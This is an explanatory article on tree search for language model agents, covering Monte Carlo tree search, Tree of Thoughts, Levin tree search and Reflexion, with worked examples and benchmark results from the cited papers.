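# Tree Search for Language Model Agents: Tree of Thoughts, Reflexion and LATS Compared

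## What does Monte Carlo tree search do, and what changes when the moves are text?

Tree search methods for language model agents try several next steps at a point in a task, score them, and continue from the better ones. A language model is a program that continues a text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. It becomes an agent when the text it writes can also trigger actions, such as running a search, clicking a button or submitting a program for testing. A model that writes straight through commits to each step, so one bad early step can spoil everything after it. Three methods from 2023 address this problem. Tree of Thoughts branches over steps of reasoning. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt, then restarts the task using that note. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) branches over reasoning and tool use together, and also keeps notes on failures.

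Of the three methods, only LATS uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an algorithm first developed for the board game Go. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adapted MCTS to language agents. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used breadth-first and depth-first search, which it describes as "relatively simple", and left MCTS for future work. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) builds no tree. Its agent finishes an attempt, receives a score, stores a written reflection, resets the environment and starts again.

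### Where the candidate steps come from

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same continuation. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Tree search depends on this randomness because running one prompt five times can produce five different next steps to compare.

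*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a prompt includes a few solved examples with the working written out, large models write out their own working and get more problems right. When asked how many cars are in a parking lot that held three before two more arrived, a model prompted this way writes down the three cars, the two arrivals and the sum 3 + 2 = 5 before giving the answer. Each such piece of intermediate text is a thought. With only eight worked examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

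A chain of thought is still a single line of reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, the simplest way to use more than one. It samples many chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The method assumes that correct chains agree with one another more than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

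Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, practically the same as with a plain vote, because the model gave correct and incorrect chains about the same probability. These probabilities are therefore not a reliable guide to which unfinished chain a tree search should explore further. The search needs an evaluator, a separate way of scoring unfinished chains.

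Voting works only when answers can match, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can, so it can't be used for essays, since no two will be identical. Each chain also runs from start to finish independently. If one starts well but goes wrong at the third step, the method doesn't go back and try a different third step.

None of this lets the model look anything up. For that it needs a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that the surrounding program recognises and carries out. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave a model three of them for answering questions from Wikipedia:

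- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the article on that entity, or similar titles if there is no such article.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string.
- `finish[answer]` ends the task.

The model then works in a loop. It writes a thought, such as which fact is still missing; it takes an action by writing one of these calls; and the program adds the result, the observation, to the text that the model reads before its next thought. A thought changes nothing outside the text and brings back no observation. The full sequence, from the question to the final answer, is a trajectory. (Shunyu Yao is the first author of both *ReAct* and *Tree of Thoughts* and a co-author of *Reflexion*, and the three papers share a good deal of vocabulary.)

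ReAct's early results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, ReAct with PaLM 540B answered 27.4% correctly, slightly below the 29.4% for chain of thought without tools. It did better at checking factual claims, with 60.9% correct against 56.3%. In a hand-labelled sample of the HotpotQA failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

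One would expect these failures from an agent that follows a single trajectory and cannot backtrack. Yao and colleagues raised accuracy to 35.1% with a crude fallback, a vote over sampled chains of thought when ReAct had no answer after seven steps. A tree makes retrying systematic, because the agent can return to any earlier point and not just to the beginning.

### Trees and simple ways to search them

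A search tree starts from a root, which is the task before any steps have been taken. Each branch is one possible step, and each node is the situation after some sequence of steps. For a language agent, that situation includes the task and everything the agent has thought, done and observed along the way. A node's children are the nodes one step further on, and a node without children is a leaf. *Tree of Thoughts* takes this idea from Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions.

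Breadth-first search goes through the tree level by level, visiting every node one step from the root, then every node two steps away. It finds the solution with the fewest steps, but it has to keep whole levels in memory, and levels grow fast.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. If the branch fails, the search backs up to the last point with an untried alternative and tries that. It needs little memory but can spend a lot of time in a part of the tree that has no solution.

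Best-first search keeps a list of all the nodes it could extend and always extends the one with the best score, wherever it is in the tree. Beam search keeps only the few best candidates at each stage. Both methods work poorly if the scores are poor. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading ordinary chain of thought as a greedy best-first search whose scoring rule is hidden inside the model. On that reading, a tree method makes the rule explicit, so that a program can act on it.

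Hard games have too many positions for these simple searches. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski et al., 2021) puts the number of possible moves per turn at about 35 in chess and 180 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million positions in chess and a billion in Go. Chess programs dealt with this by stopping early and scoring the unfinished game with a hand-written formula. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley et al., 2012) points out that nobody had a reliable formula for Go.

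### The four phases of MCTS

MCTS estimates how good a position is without a formula. It plays from the position to the end many times with random moves and averages the results. The average of thousands of games is quite informative, even though a single random game is almost useless as evidence, and only finished games need a score. Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published the method in 2006. According to Świechowski and colleagues, it took Go programs from the level of an average amateur to an advanced one, 5 dan, just short of professional play.

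The algorithm repeats a cycle of four phases for as long as time allows.

Selection starts at the root and walks down the part of the tree that already exists, choosing a child at each level, until it reaches a leaf. Expansion adds one or more children below that leaf, each for a move that the search has not yet tried there. Simulation plays from a new node to the end of the game, in the simplest version with random moves, and notes the result as a number, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Backpropagation carries that number back up the path to the root. Every node on the path counts one more visit and updates its value, the average result of all the simulations that have passed through it. (The training algorithm for neural networks has the same name and is a different thing.)

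Most of the cleverness is in selection. A search that always went to the child with the best average would settle on whichever move got lucky early. A search that treated all children alike would spend most of its time on bad moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler must divide a limited number of coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have had too few tries to judge. Their rule is UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, it gives each child a score:

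UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

Here s is the child and p its parent. V(s) is the child's value, the average result so far. N(s) and N(p) are the numbers of visits to the child and to the parent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight w controls how much the search explores. The search selects the child with the highest score.

The second term is a bonus that favors children the search has visited less often. It shrinks each time the search visits the child and grows slowly while the search goes elsewhere, so no child is permanently excluded. An unvisited child would make the denominator zero, so the usual advice is to try every move once before applying the formula. For values between 0 and 1, Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual starting setting for w.

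Take w = 1 and a parent with 10 visits, spread over three children:

| Child | Value | Visits | Bonus | UCT score | UCT score after one more trial of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.72 | 1.19 |

C has the highest score despite having the worst record, because a single visit is weak evidence that it is bad, so the search tries C again. Suppose the trial fails, for a reward of 0. C now has two visits and a value of (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. Its bonus has dropped to about 1.09, and its score is now below the other two. The scores of A and B have each risen by 0.01 because their parent now has 11 visits, and the search tries B next.

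A small w favors children that have done well so far. With w = 0.25, the first choice would have been A, the child with the best average. Its score would have been about 0.75, against 0.72 for B and 0.58 for C.

The program uses the UCT score only to choose where to search next. When time runs out, it plays the move with the best average result. If it stopped now, it would play A, even though its last two choices were other moves. The program can stop at any time and return a move, which is better supported the more cycles it has run. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of limited length with a fixed number of actions at each state, the chance of picking a wrong move at the root shrinks to zero as the number of cycles grows. Their proof assumes a simulator, a program that returns the next state and the reward for any action.

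### When a move is a piece of text

In principle, the tree looks much the same with a language model. Having no opponent makes the search simpler, but almost everything else gets harder. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that the search looks for one good sequence of steps and does not have to model an opponent's replies.

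The first change is that the possible moves can't all be listed. A Go program can list every legal move on the board, but the next step in an argument could be any sentence, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. Tool calls hardly narrow this down, because `search[...]` accepts any string between the brackets. Since the search can't try every move once, the methods sample a few continuations from the model, often five, and treat those as if they were the only moves. The number of continuations sampled is called the expansion width, n.

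Sampling keeps the tree to a manageable size by limiting the search to steps the model proposes. It also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the proof only covers choosing among a known set of actions. If none of the five samples contains the step that solves the problem, more visits to those five will not lead to it.

The rules of Go define a move, but in a text search the designer also has to choose how long each move is. A step can be a few words, an equation, a paragraph or a complete solution. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short steps let the search correct course more often but produce a larger tree that takes more compute to search, while long steps keep the tree small but give vaguer feedback on what went wrong.

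Each move also takes much more computation when the moves are text. A random move in a simulated game takes very little, so Kocsis and Szepesvári could run their algorithm for hundreds of thousands of cycles on artificial game trees. The number of cycles it needed to find the right move grew roughly as the square root of the number of possible complete games, which is far fewer than trying every game but still many. A step in text requires at least one call to a language model, and scoring it may require another. For mathematics, the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues gives 16 to 128 simulations per problem as typical.

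In a language tree, a node's average score may rest on very few visits. Suppose a search runs 50 trajectories with five children at every node and spreads them evenly. Each child of the root gets 10 visits, each grandchild gets two, and the next level has more nodes than visits. UCT would concentrate visits on promising branches, which makes the averages there more reliable but leaves the other branches with even fewer visits. An average over two results is a poor basis for a decision, so much depends on the score a node receives when it first appears.

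In a game, that first score comes from a simulation, which requires knowing what each move leads to. For pure reasoning, the next state is just the old text with the new step added. The result of using a tool is often harder to predict, since the only sure way to learn what a search engine will return is to send it the query. LATS takes its actions in the real environment, whereas RAP, another method from 2023, has the language model predict the outcome. Real actions give true observations, but trying a second branch then requires getting back to the earlier state. This is easy when copying back the old text is enough and harder when the agent has already placed an order.

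Neither an unfinished Go position nor a partly written answer has an exact score. In Go, random moves can finish the game with little compute, and the rules then determine the result. Random text doesn't lead to a solution, so the language model has to generate every continuation itself, which takes more compute. Even a finished answer may be impossible to score reliably. A program can be run against tests, but an answer to a factual question usually has nothing to check it against unless a benchmark supplies the solution.

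The common substitute is to show a language model the partial work and ask how promising it looks, on a scale from 1 to 10 or in words such as "sure" and "impossible". In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues present this as a third way to evaluate partial work in a search, alongside the rules that programmers wrote for the chess computer Deep Blue and the evaluation that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in training. It is flexible and needs no training data. But unlike the average of many finished games, it only predicts how the work will turn out, and asking the same model again may not correct a wrong prediction. In MCTS, real results can outweigh the prediction once enough of them have come back up the tree, so Wei and colleagues expect MCTS to do better than Tree of Thoughts on long problems where intermediate steps look deceptively good. With a few dozen trajectories,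 enough results to outweigh a prediction can build up mainly near the root.

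## How does Tree of Thoughts search over reasoning steps?

To apply Tree of Thoughts to a task, a designer must decide how large each thought should be, how the model generates candidates, how to score them, and which search algorithm to use. In 2023 Yao and colleagues made these choices separately for three tasks: a number puzzle called the Game of 24, a short piece of creative writing, and small crosswords. A program prompts the model once to generate thoughts and again, with a different prompt, to evaluate them, while the program keeps track of the tree.

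### The four design choices

A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce several good and different ones, so a whole book is too long to write coherently as one thought. It also has to be large enough for the model to judge whether it helps, which a single token usually isn't. In the Game of 24 a thought is one equation, in the crossword it is one word for the grid, and in the writing task it is a plan for the whole passage.

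The program can generate candidates by sampling independently from the same prompt several times. This suits long thoughts, such as plans, because two samples are rarely identical. It would produce many duplicates with short thoughts, so for those Yao and colleagues ask the model to list possible next steps in a single response, which lets each suggestion take account of earlier ones.

Neither approach guarantees real variety. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, warns that models trained on human preferences tend to fill a list of proposed steps with a few highly probable ideas. Independent samples can also differ in little besides wording. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used a one-level Tree of Thoughts to write eight responses to each prompt in a creative-writing benchmark. At a temperature of 0.7, the eight responses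 fell into an average of only 2.27 groups that differed in substance. Raising the temperature to 1.0, which makes sampling more random, increased the average only to 2.78. In their own method, a controller picks a different approach for each branch, such as a different target audience, and the program makes the text begin accordingly. This raised the two averages to 4.57 and 4.94.

To evaluate nodes, the program can ask the model for the value of one node at a time, as a number or a label. The model can try out a few continuations before it answers, or rule a node out on common sense. Alternatively, the program can hold a vote, showing the model several candidates together and asking it to pick the most promising. Yao and colleagues use votes when quality is hard to score, as with the coherence of a passage. A vote only ranks the candidates shown together, so, as Sharon points out, it can't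 compare nodes from different parts of the tree. Repeating either kind of prompt and combining the answers makes the result less noisy but takes more model calls.

Yao and colleagues tried two searches. The one they call breadth-first search works level by level:

1. Start with the task as the only node.
2. Generate up to k candidate thoughts from every node kept so far.
3. Score all the resulting nodes and keep the b best, where b is the breadth limit.
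4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then write the final output from the best node.

Sharon classifies this as a beam search because the program permanently discards any node outside the top b, even if all the nodes ranked above it turn out to be dead ends. With b = 1, the program follows a single path but still chooses each step from several candidates.

Depth-first search in Tree of Thoughts sorts the candidates at a node and starts with the most promising. If that candidate's value is above a set threshold, the program moves to it and repeats the process. Otherwise, the program prunes the candidate and its subtree, then tries the next one. Because it backtracks, this search can return to an alternative it passed over earlier, which beam search can't, but it never returns to one that the evaluator has rejected.

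### The Game of 24, step by step

The player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each thought combines two of the remaining numbers into one, so three thoughts finish the game.

Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reproduces the prompts from the code that Yao and colleagues released. The proposal prompt contains one worked example, which lists eight possible next steps for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, followed by the current numbers. Because the prompt doesn't include the target, 24, the model lists plausible arithmetic steps without aiming for it, and the evaluator has to steer the search.

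From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the proposals might include these:

- 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13
- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10

The evaluator is given only the remaining numbers and tries a few combinations. With 10, 13 and 13 it gets results such as 36 and 39, and answers "impossible", which is correct. With 4, 4 and 10 it can find (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 and answer "sure". It answers "maybe" ("likely" in the released prompt) when these trials fail but the numbers look about the right size. So 6, 9 and 13 should get "sure" if the evaluator happens to try 6 × (13 − 9), and "maybe" if it doesn't.

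The program collects three evaluations of each node and adds them up, counting 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". It then keeps the five nodes with the highest totals, so a node rated "impossible" can survive if fewer than five others score higher. The weights also favor optimistic mistakes, since one "sure" and two "impossible" ratings add up to 20.002, while three "likely" ratings add up to 3.

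Suppose the search keeps the node with 6, 9 and 13. From there, 13 − 6 = 7 leaves 7 and 9, which can't make 24, while 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6. The last thought is 4 × 6 = 24, and a final prompt turns the three equations into a single expression.

The quick trials are rough even in the examples that show the model how to evaluate. Two of them, (5, 6, 6) and (5, 7, 8), get the label "likely" after two failed attempts each. But 5 × 6 − 6 is 24, while no combination of 5, 7 and 8 gives 24.

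The search can also waste some of the five places it keeps on duplicates. Taking 13 − 9 first and 10 − 4 second leaves the same two numbers as the reverse order, but the program treats the results as different nodes and may keep both. Here a program could detect the duplicate by comparing the remaining numbers. Sharon lists the general case as an open problem, because it is much harder to tell whether two passages of free text lead to the same situation.

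### What the 2023 experiments found

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments in May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Their scores are weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do on the same puzzles.

The Tree of Thoughts paper tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder puzzles from a set of 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles, sorted by how long people need to solve them. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly, 4.0% with chain of thought, and 9.0% with a vote over 100 chains. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 45% when the search kept one candidate at each step (b = 1) and 74% when it kept five (b = 5). Scoring several candidates before each step and keeping only one thus accounted for more than half of the improvement over chain of thought.

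This is partly because about 60% of the chain-of-thought samples had already failed after the first step. Their first few symbols, such as "4 + 9", made it impossible to reach 24.

A tree uses far more computation than one chain, so a fairer comparison gives the simpler methods more attempts. If a game counts as solved when any of 100 samples is right, direct answers solve 33% of games and chains of thought solve 49%. This comparison favors the simpler methods, because someone has to check all 100 answers to find the right one, while the tree search chooses its own answer. In another baseline, GPT-4 solved 27% of games by revising a direct answer up to ten times, with feedback after each attempt on whether the equation was correct.

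According to the appendix, the tree cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains and $0.13 for 100 direct answers. The tree generated about 5,500 tokens and the 100 chains about 6,700, so the tree solved about 50% more games with a similar amount of text.

Tree of Thoughts solved only 19% with the weaker GPT-3.5. Yao and colleagues then split generation and evaluation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 generating steps and GPT-4 evaluating them, the search solved 31%, and with the roles swapped it solved 64%. Good proposals mattered more than good evaluations in this game, because an evaluator can only choose among the steps the generator proposes.

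In the writing task, the model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. It wrote five plans and voted five times for the best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. GPT-4 also graded the results for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Passages written with Tree of Thoughts averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct answers. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the other 38 pairs about equally coherent.

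This is weaker evidence than the Game of 24 results. The same model wrote, selected and graded the passages, and the human judges had designed Tree of Thoughts. A much simpler approach also scored slightly higher than the tree. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised a direct answer, the average rose from 6.19 to 7.67. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91. The tree cost $0.32 per passage, against $0.07 for chain of thought.

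Yao and colleagues tested depth-first search on 20 crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. At every node, the program lists the letters already fixed for each open clue, prompts the model five times for words to fill in next, and ranks the suggestions by the model's stated confidence. The evaluator then checks whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer. If one doesn't, the program prunes the node and backtracks. It stops after 100 steps and submits the deepest node it has reached. The table gives the percentage of letters, words and whole puzzles correct, including results for the variants that Yao and colleagues ran to see which parts of the method mattered.

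| Method | Letters | Words | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Same search, best node picked with the answer key | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Removing backtracking hurt performance most, cutting the share of correct words from 60% to 20%, even though the program could still overwrite words it had already entered. The program submitted the deepest node, which wasn't always the right one. The row with the answer key shows that the search had found three more complete solutions than it submitted.

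Pruning helped on average but also discarded correct work. Small crosswords contain many rare words, and GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct entries that it didn't recognize. For example, it misjudged "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the full solution in four of the 20 puzzles, although it submitted only one of those solutions. The normal version had failed to solve three of those four puzzles within its 100 steps. These counts are small, but they show that the evaluator cut off some branches that led to the answer.

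### What the method leaves out

Tree of Thoughts cannot consult a dictionary to check a word such as "agend", because it takes no actions and receives no observations. Each node contains only the task and the model's own thoughts. If the model lacks a fact, another branch only produces another guess, and the evaluator is likely to lack the fact too because it is the same model. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge, Yao and colleagues saw accuracy rise only from 82% with chain of thought to 83% with the tree, which they attributed to missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning. The gain was also small on the school maths problems of GSM8K, from 86% to 90%, because chain of thought already solved most of them.

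Someone also has to design the steps by hand. For the Game of 24, the designers knew before the search began that a solution splits into three equations. They wrote separate prompts for proposing and evaluating steps, and chose the evaluation labels and their weights. None of that carries over to the crossword. For a task with no obvious unit of progress, Tree of Thoughts gives only general advice on how large a thought should be.

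The number of steps is usually also fixed. Bamberger and colleagues argue that this makes the model continue after it has effectively finished, or stop before it has reasoned enough. Their controller can finish early instead.

A fixed breadth has a similar drawback, since an easy puzzle gets the same number of branches as a hard one. In *Plan of Thoughts*, Liu (2024) replaced the beam with a Monte Carlo planner that can continue a branch, return to an earlier step or generate a new one, and spends more time on harder games. It solved 89.4% of 100 games from the same Game of 24 collection, with GPT-3.5 generating the thoughts and a newer version of GPT-4 evaluating them. Yao and colleagues got 31% when they divided these tasks similarly, so a longer and more flexible search may make up for a weak generator. The comparison is imperfect because the model versions differed and Liu allowed up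 to an hour per game, although 83.7% of the cases took less than ten minutes. Liu also expects Tree of Thoughts to come close to this result with a larger b.

### Tree of Thoughts as heuristic search

Computer scientists have studied searches like these for decades as heuristic search, where a heuristic is an estimate the program uses to choose which node to try next. Sharon translates Tree of Thoughts into those terms to see which of the field's results still apply.

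The A* algorithm ranks each node by the cost of the path so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* is certain to find the cheapest solution. Tree of Thoughts has no comparable guarantee. Its evaluator estimates how likely a node is to succeed, not how far it is from the goal, and a prompted model's estimate may be too high or too low. None of the dozen implementations that Sharon compares calculates its heuristic from an explicit model of the task. Several can check a finished answer exactly, for example by working out whether an expression equals 24, but all of them rely on a language model's estimate before then.

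The language model can propose different steps when the program returns to a node. Most proofs that a search will eventually find a solution assume that a node always has the same children, so they don't apply to Tree of Thoughts.

Sharon finds that when solutions are short, as in the Game of 24, programs tend to compare several partial solutions at each level. When solutions are longer, as in the crosswords, programs tend to follow one path to its end before trying another. Sharon is describing what researchers have built and doesn't claim that these pairings are the best ones.

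### Using the model's own probabilities

Evaluation accounts for much of the method's cost. If GPT-4 proposes eight first steps in the Game of 24 and then six from each of the five nodes kept, the first two levels take six calls for proposals and 38 × 3 = 114 evaluations. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, removed the evaluations altogether. They adapted Levin tree search, a 2018 algorithm, which needs only the probabilities that the model computes anyway while it generates each thought. It ranks every node by

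cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

Here g(s) is the number of thoughts between the root and node s, and π(s) is the probability of the whole path, which is the product of its thoughts' probabilities. This makes it a best-first search in which the lowest cost is the best score. It explores short, probable paths first and postpones any path that becomes long or improbable.

Suppose the model slightly prefers step A to step B, but the solution lies below B:

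| Node | Thoughts from the root | Path probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| B | 1 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| The solution, below B | 2 | 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.441 | 4.54 |
| Each of A's two children | 2 | 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255 | 7.84 |

A depth-first search that follows the higher probability explores everything below A before trying B. If it reaches a complete but wrong answer there, it returns that answer and never tries B. Levin search expands A, finds that A's children rank below B, switches to B and reaches the solution.

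Before it reaches a finished answer, the algorithm extends at most c nodes, where c is the lowest cost of any finished answer in the tree. In the example, c is 4.54, so it extends no more than four nodes. The limit holds because every node extended before that point has a cost of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its path probability. The depths of the tips of the explored tree add up to at least the number of nodes extended, and the tips' path probabilities add up to no more than 1, so the number of nodes extended can't exceed c.

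This guarantee covers only the tree that the model sampled, and a finished answer may still be wrong. The limit also grows quickly with the length of the solution. For a solution of ten thoughts, each with a probability of one half, it is 10 / 0.5¹⁰, or 10,240 nodes. The method also needs independent samples. In a list of proposals, each item's probability depends on the items before it, so the probabilities aren't comparable.

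Pendurkar and Sharon tested four small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on rearranging stacks of blocks, answering logic questions and sorting five numbers. They compared Levin search with a depth-first search, which also used the model to evaluate each thought on the first two tasks. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Levin search was more accurate in 21 and equally accurate in the other seven. The largest gap was on the logic questions with the 8-billion-parameter model, where Levin search scored 70.4% and depth-first search 49.0%. Beam search did about as well as Levin search on the easiest block problems but worse on harder ones, because extending three nodes at every level used up the budget.

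In the sorting task, depth-first search used the same probabilities as Levin search and neither method made evaluation calls, so the comparison separates the effect of search order from the savings on evaluations. On 100 arrays, Levin search had a modest advantage of 3 to 5 percentage points for three of the four models and tied for the fourth.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding on self-consistency that a model gives correct and incorrect chains about the same probability. Levin search only needs the probabilities to be more useful than the alternative, even if they don't reliably pick out correct answers. In these tests, the alternative was a small model judging its own steps, which took an extra call each time. Accuracy was still often low. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Levin search solved 28.6% of the four-step block problems, against 19.0% for depth-first search.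 Pendurkar and Sharon left out the Game of 24 because the smallest model wrote invalid operations more than 40% of the time, so their results can't be compared directly with the 74% that GPT-4 reached in 2023.

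## What does Reflexion carry from one attempt to the next?

Reflexion carries forward a written reflection on what went wrong, which the model reads before its next attempt. Tree of Thoughts keeps no such record when it prunes a branch. Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's method verbal reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, whereas Reflexion changes only the prompt.

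### The loop

The same language model can act and reflect, with a different prompt for each role. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The actor, usually a ReAct agent, works on the task from beginning to end and produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory as a success or a failure. It may query a simulator, compare an answer with the benchmark's, or run a program against tests.
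3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection. Its prompt includes two examples of a failed trajectory paired with a good reflection.
4. The program adds the reflection to a memory that holds at most three entries, or one in the programming tasks. When the memory is full, the oldest entry drops out.
5. The program resets the environment, and the actor starts again with the memory in its prompt.

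Shinn and colleagues limited the score to 1 or 0, even where the environment offered more detail, so that the method would work on many kinds of task. The self-reflection model therefore has to infer which of perhaps thirty steps caused the failure.

All of these attempts would branch from the root if drawn as a tree. The program never samples several next steps at an intermediate point, and it can't return to step 12 of a failed attempt and try something different. If the first eleven steps were right, the actor has to repeat them and may get them wrong this time. However, Reflexion requires less of the environment than a tree search does, because it needs a way to restart the task but not to restore a half-finished state.

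### A mug and a desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the loop with a task from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where the agent types commands to move around and handle objects. In this task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

In its first attempt, the agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, which holds both the mug and the lamp. It picks up the mug but overlooks the lamp and goes on to desk 2, which has no lamp. It still writes that it has found one and twice tries to use it. Both times the simulator returns "Nothing happens", and the attempt fails.

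In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and notes that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. Without reflections, the agent needed six attempts.

The diagnosis in this reflection is poor. The order of the search wasn't the problem, and the agent took the mug first anyway in the second attempt. The reflection helped because it noted where the lamp was, which the agent would otherwise have lost at the reset, and because the room had the same layout the second time.

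### Households, questions and shopping

Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-3 on 134 ALFWorld tasks, and it solved 63% on the first attempt. They then let it retry the unsolved tasks, with and without reflections, until a further trial brought no improvement. With reflections, it solved 130 tasks (97%) over 12 trials, counting a task as solved if any attempt worked. Without them, it reached 75%, but that run may have stopped earlier under the same rule, so 75% isn't necessarily what 12 plain retries would achieve.

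On 100 HotPotQA questions, the program compared each answer with the benchmark's and revealed whether it was correct, a signal known as oracle feedback. In an early version of the paper, an agent with Wikipedia search improved from 32% to 54% correct over seven trials. The same agent without reflections started at 34% and solved no additional questions by retrying.

Shinn and colleagues tested whether a reflection does more than remind the model of its last attempt. They used a version of the task without search, in which the agent received the relevant passages and only had to reason about them. An agent that saw its last trajectory and reflected on it scored 8 percentage points higher, or eight questions, than one that only saw the trajectory.

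Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They suggest that ALFWorld is easier to explore because the observations show which actions are possible. In a store, a poor search query may return the wrong products without any hint of a better query, and the agent has to come up with something quite different.

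### Programs that pass the wrong tests

For programming tasks, the agent writes its own tests. Reflexion discards any with invalid syntax and keeps up to six of the rest, and the agent revises its code until it passes them or runs out of attempts. The benchmark's tests stay hidden until the agent submits its final code, so they can't guide its revisions.

Reflexion raised GPT-4's Python score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues also measured how often the self-written tests were misleading. All figures are percentages, and HumanEval in Rust covers only the 50 hardest problems.

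| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed the agent's tests | Correct programs among those that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80 | 91 | 1 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80 | 77 | 16 | 59 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60 | 68 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 71 | 75 | 16 | 51 |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor MBPP result to wrong programs that passed the tests. In Python, the rate of these false passes was 16.3% for MBPP and 1.4% for HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without reflecting on it.

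This can't be the whole explanation, because MBPP in Rust had about the same rate and still improved. If the first program is wrong but passes its tests, the agent submits what it would have submitted without Reflexion, so the error limits the gain but doesn't cause a loss. To fall below the starting score, the agent has to replace correct programs with wrong ones. This can happen when a faulty test fails a correct program, and MBPP in Python had the highest share of such failures, at 59%. The three-point drop could also be due to chance.

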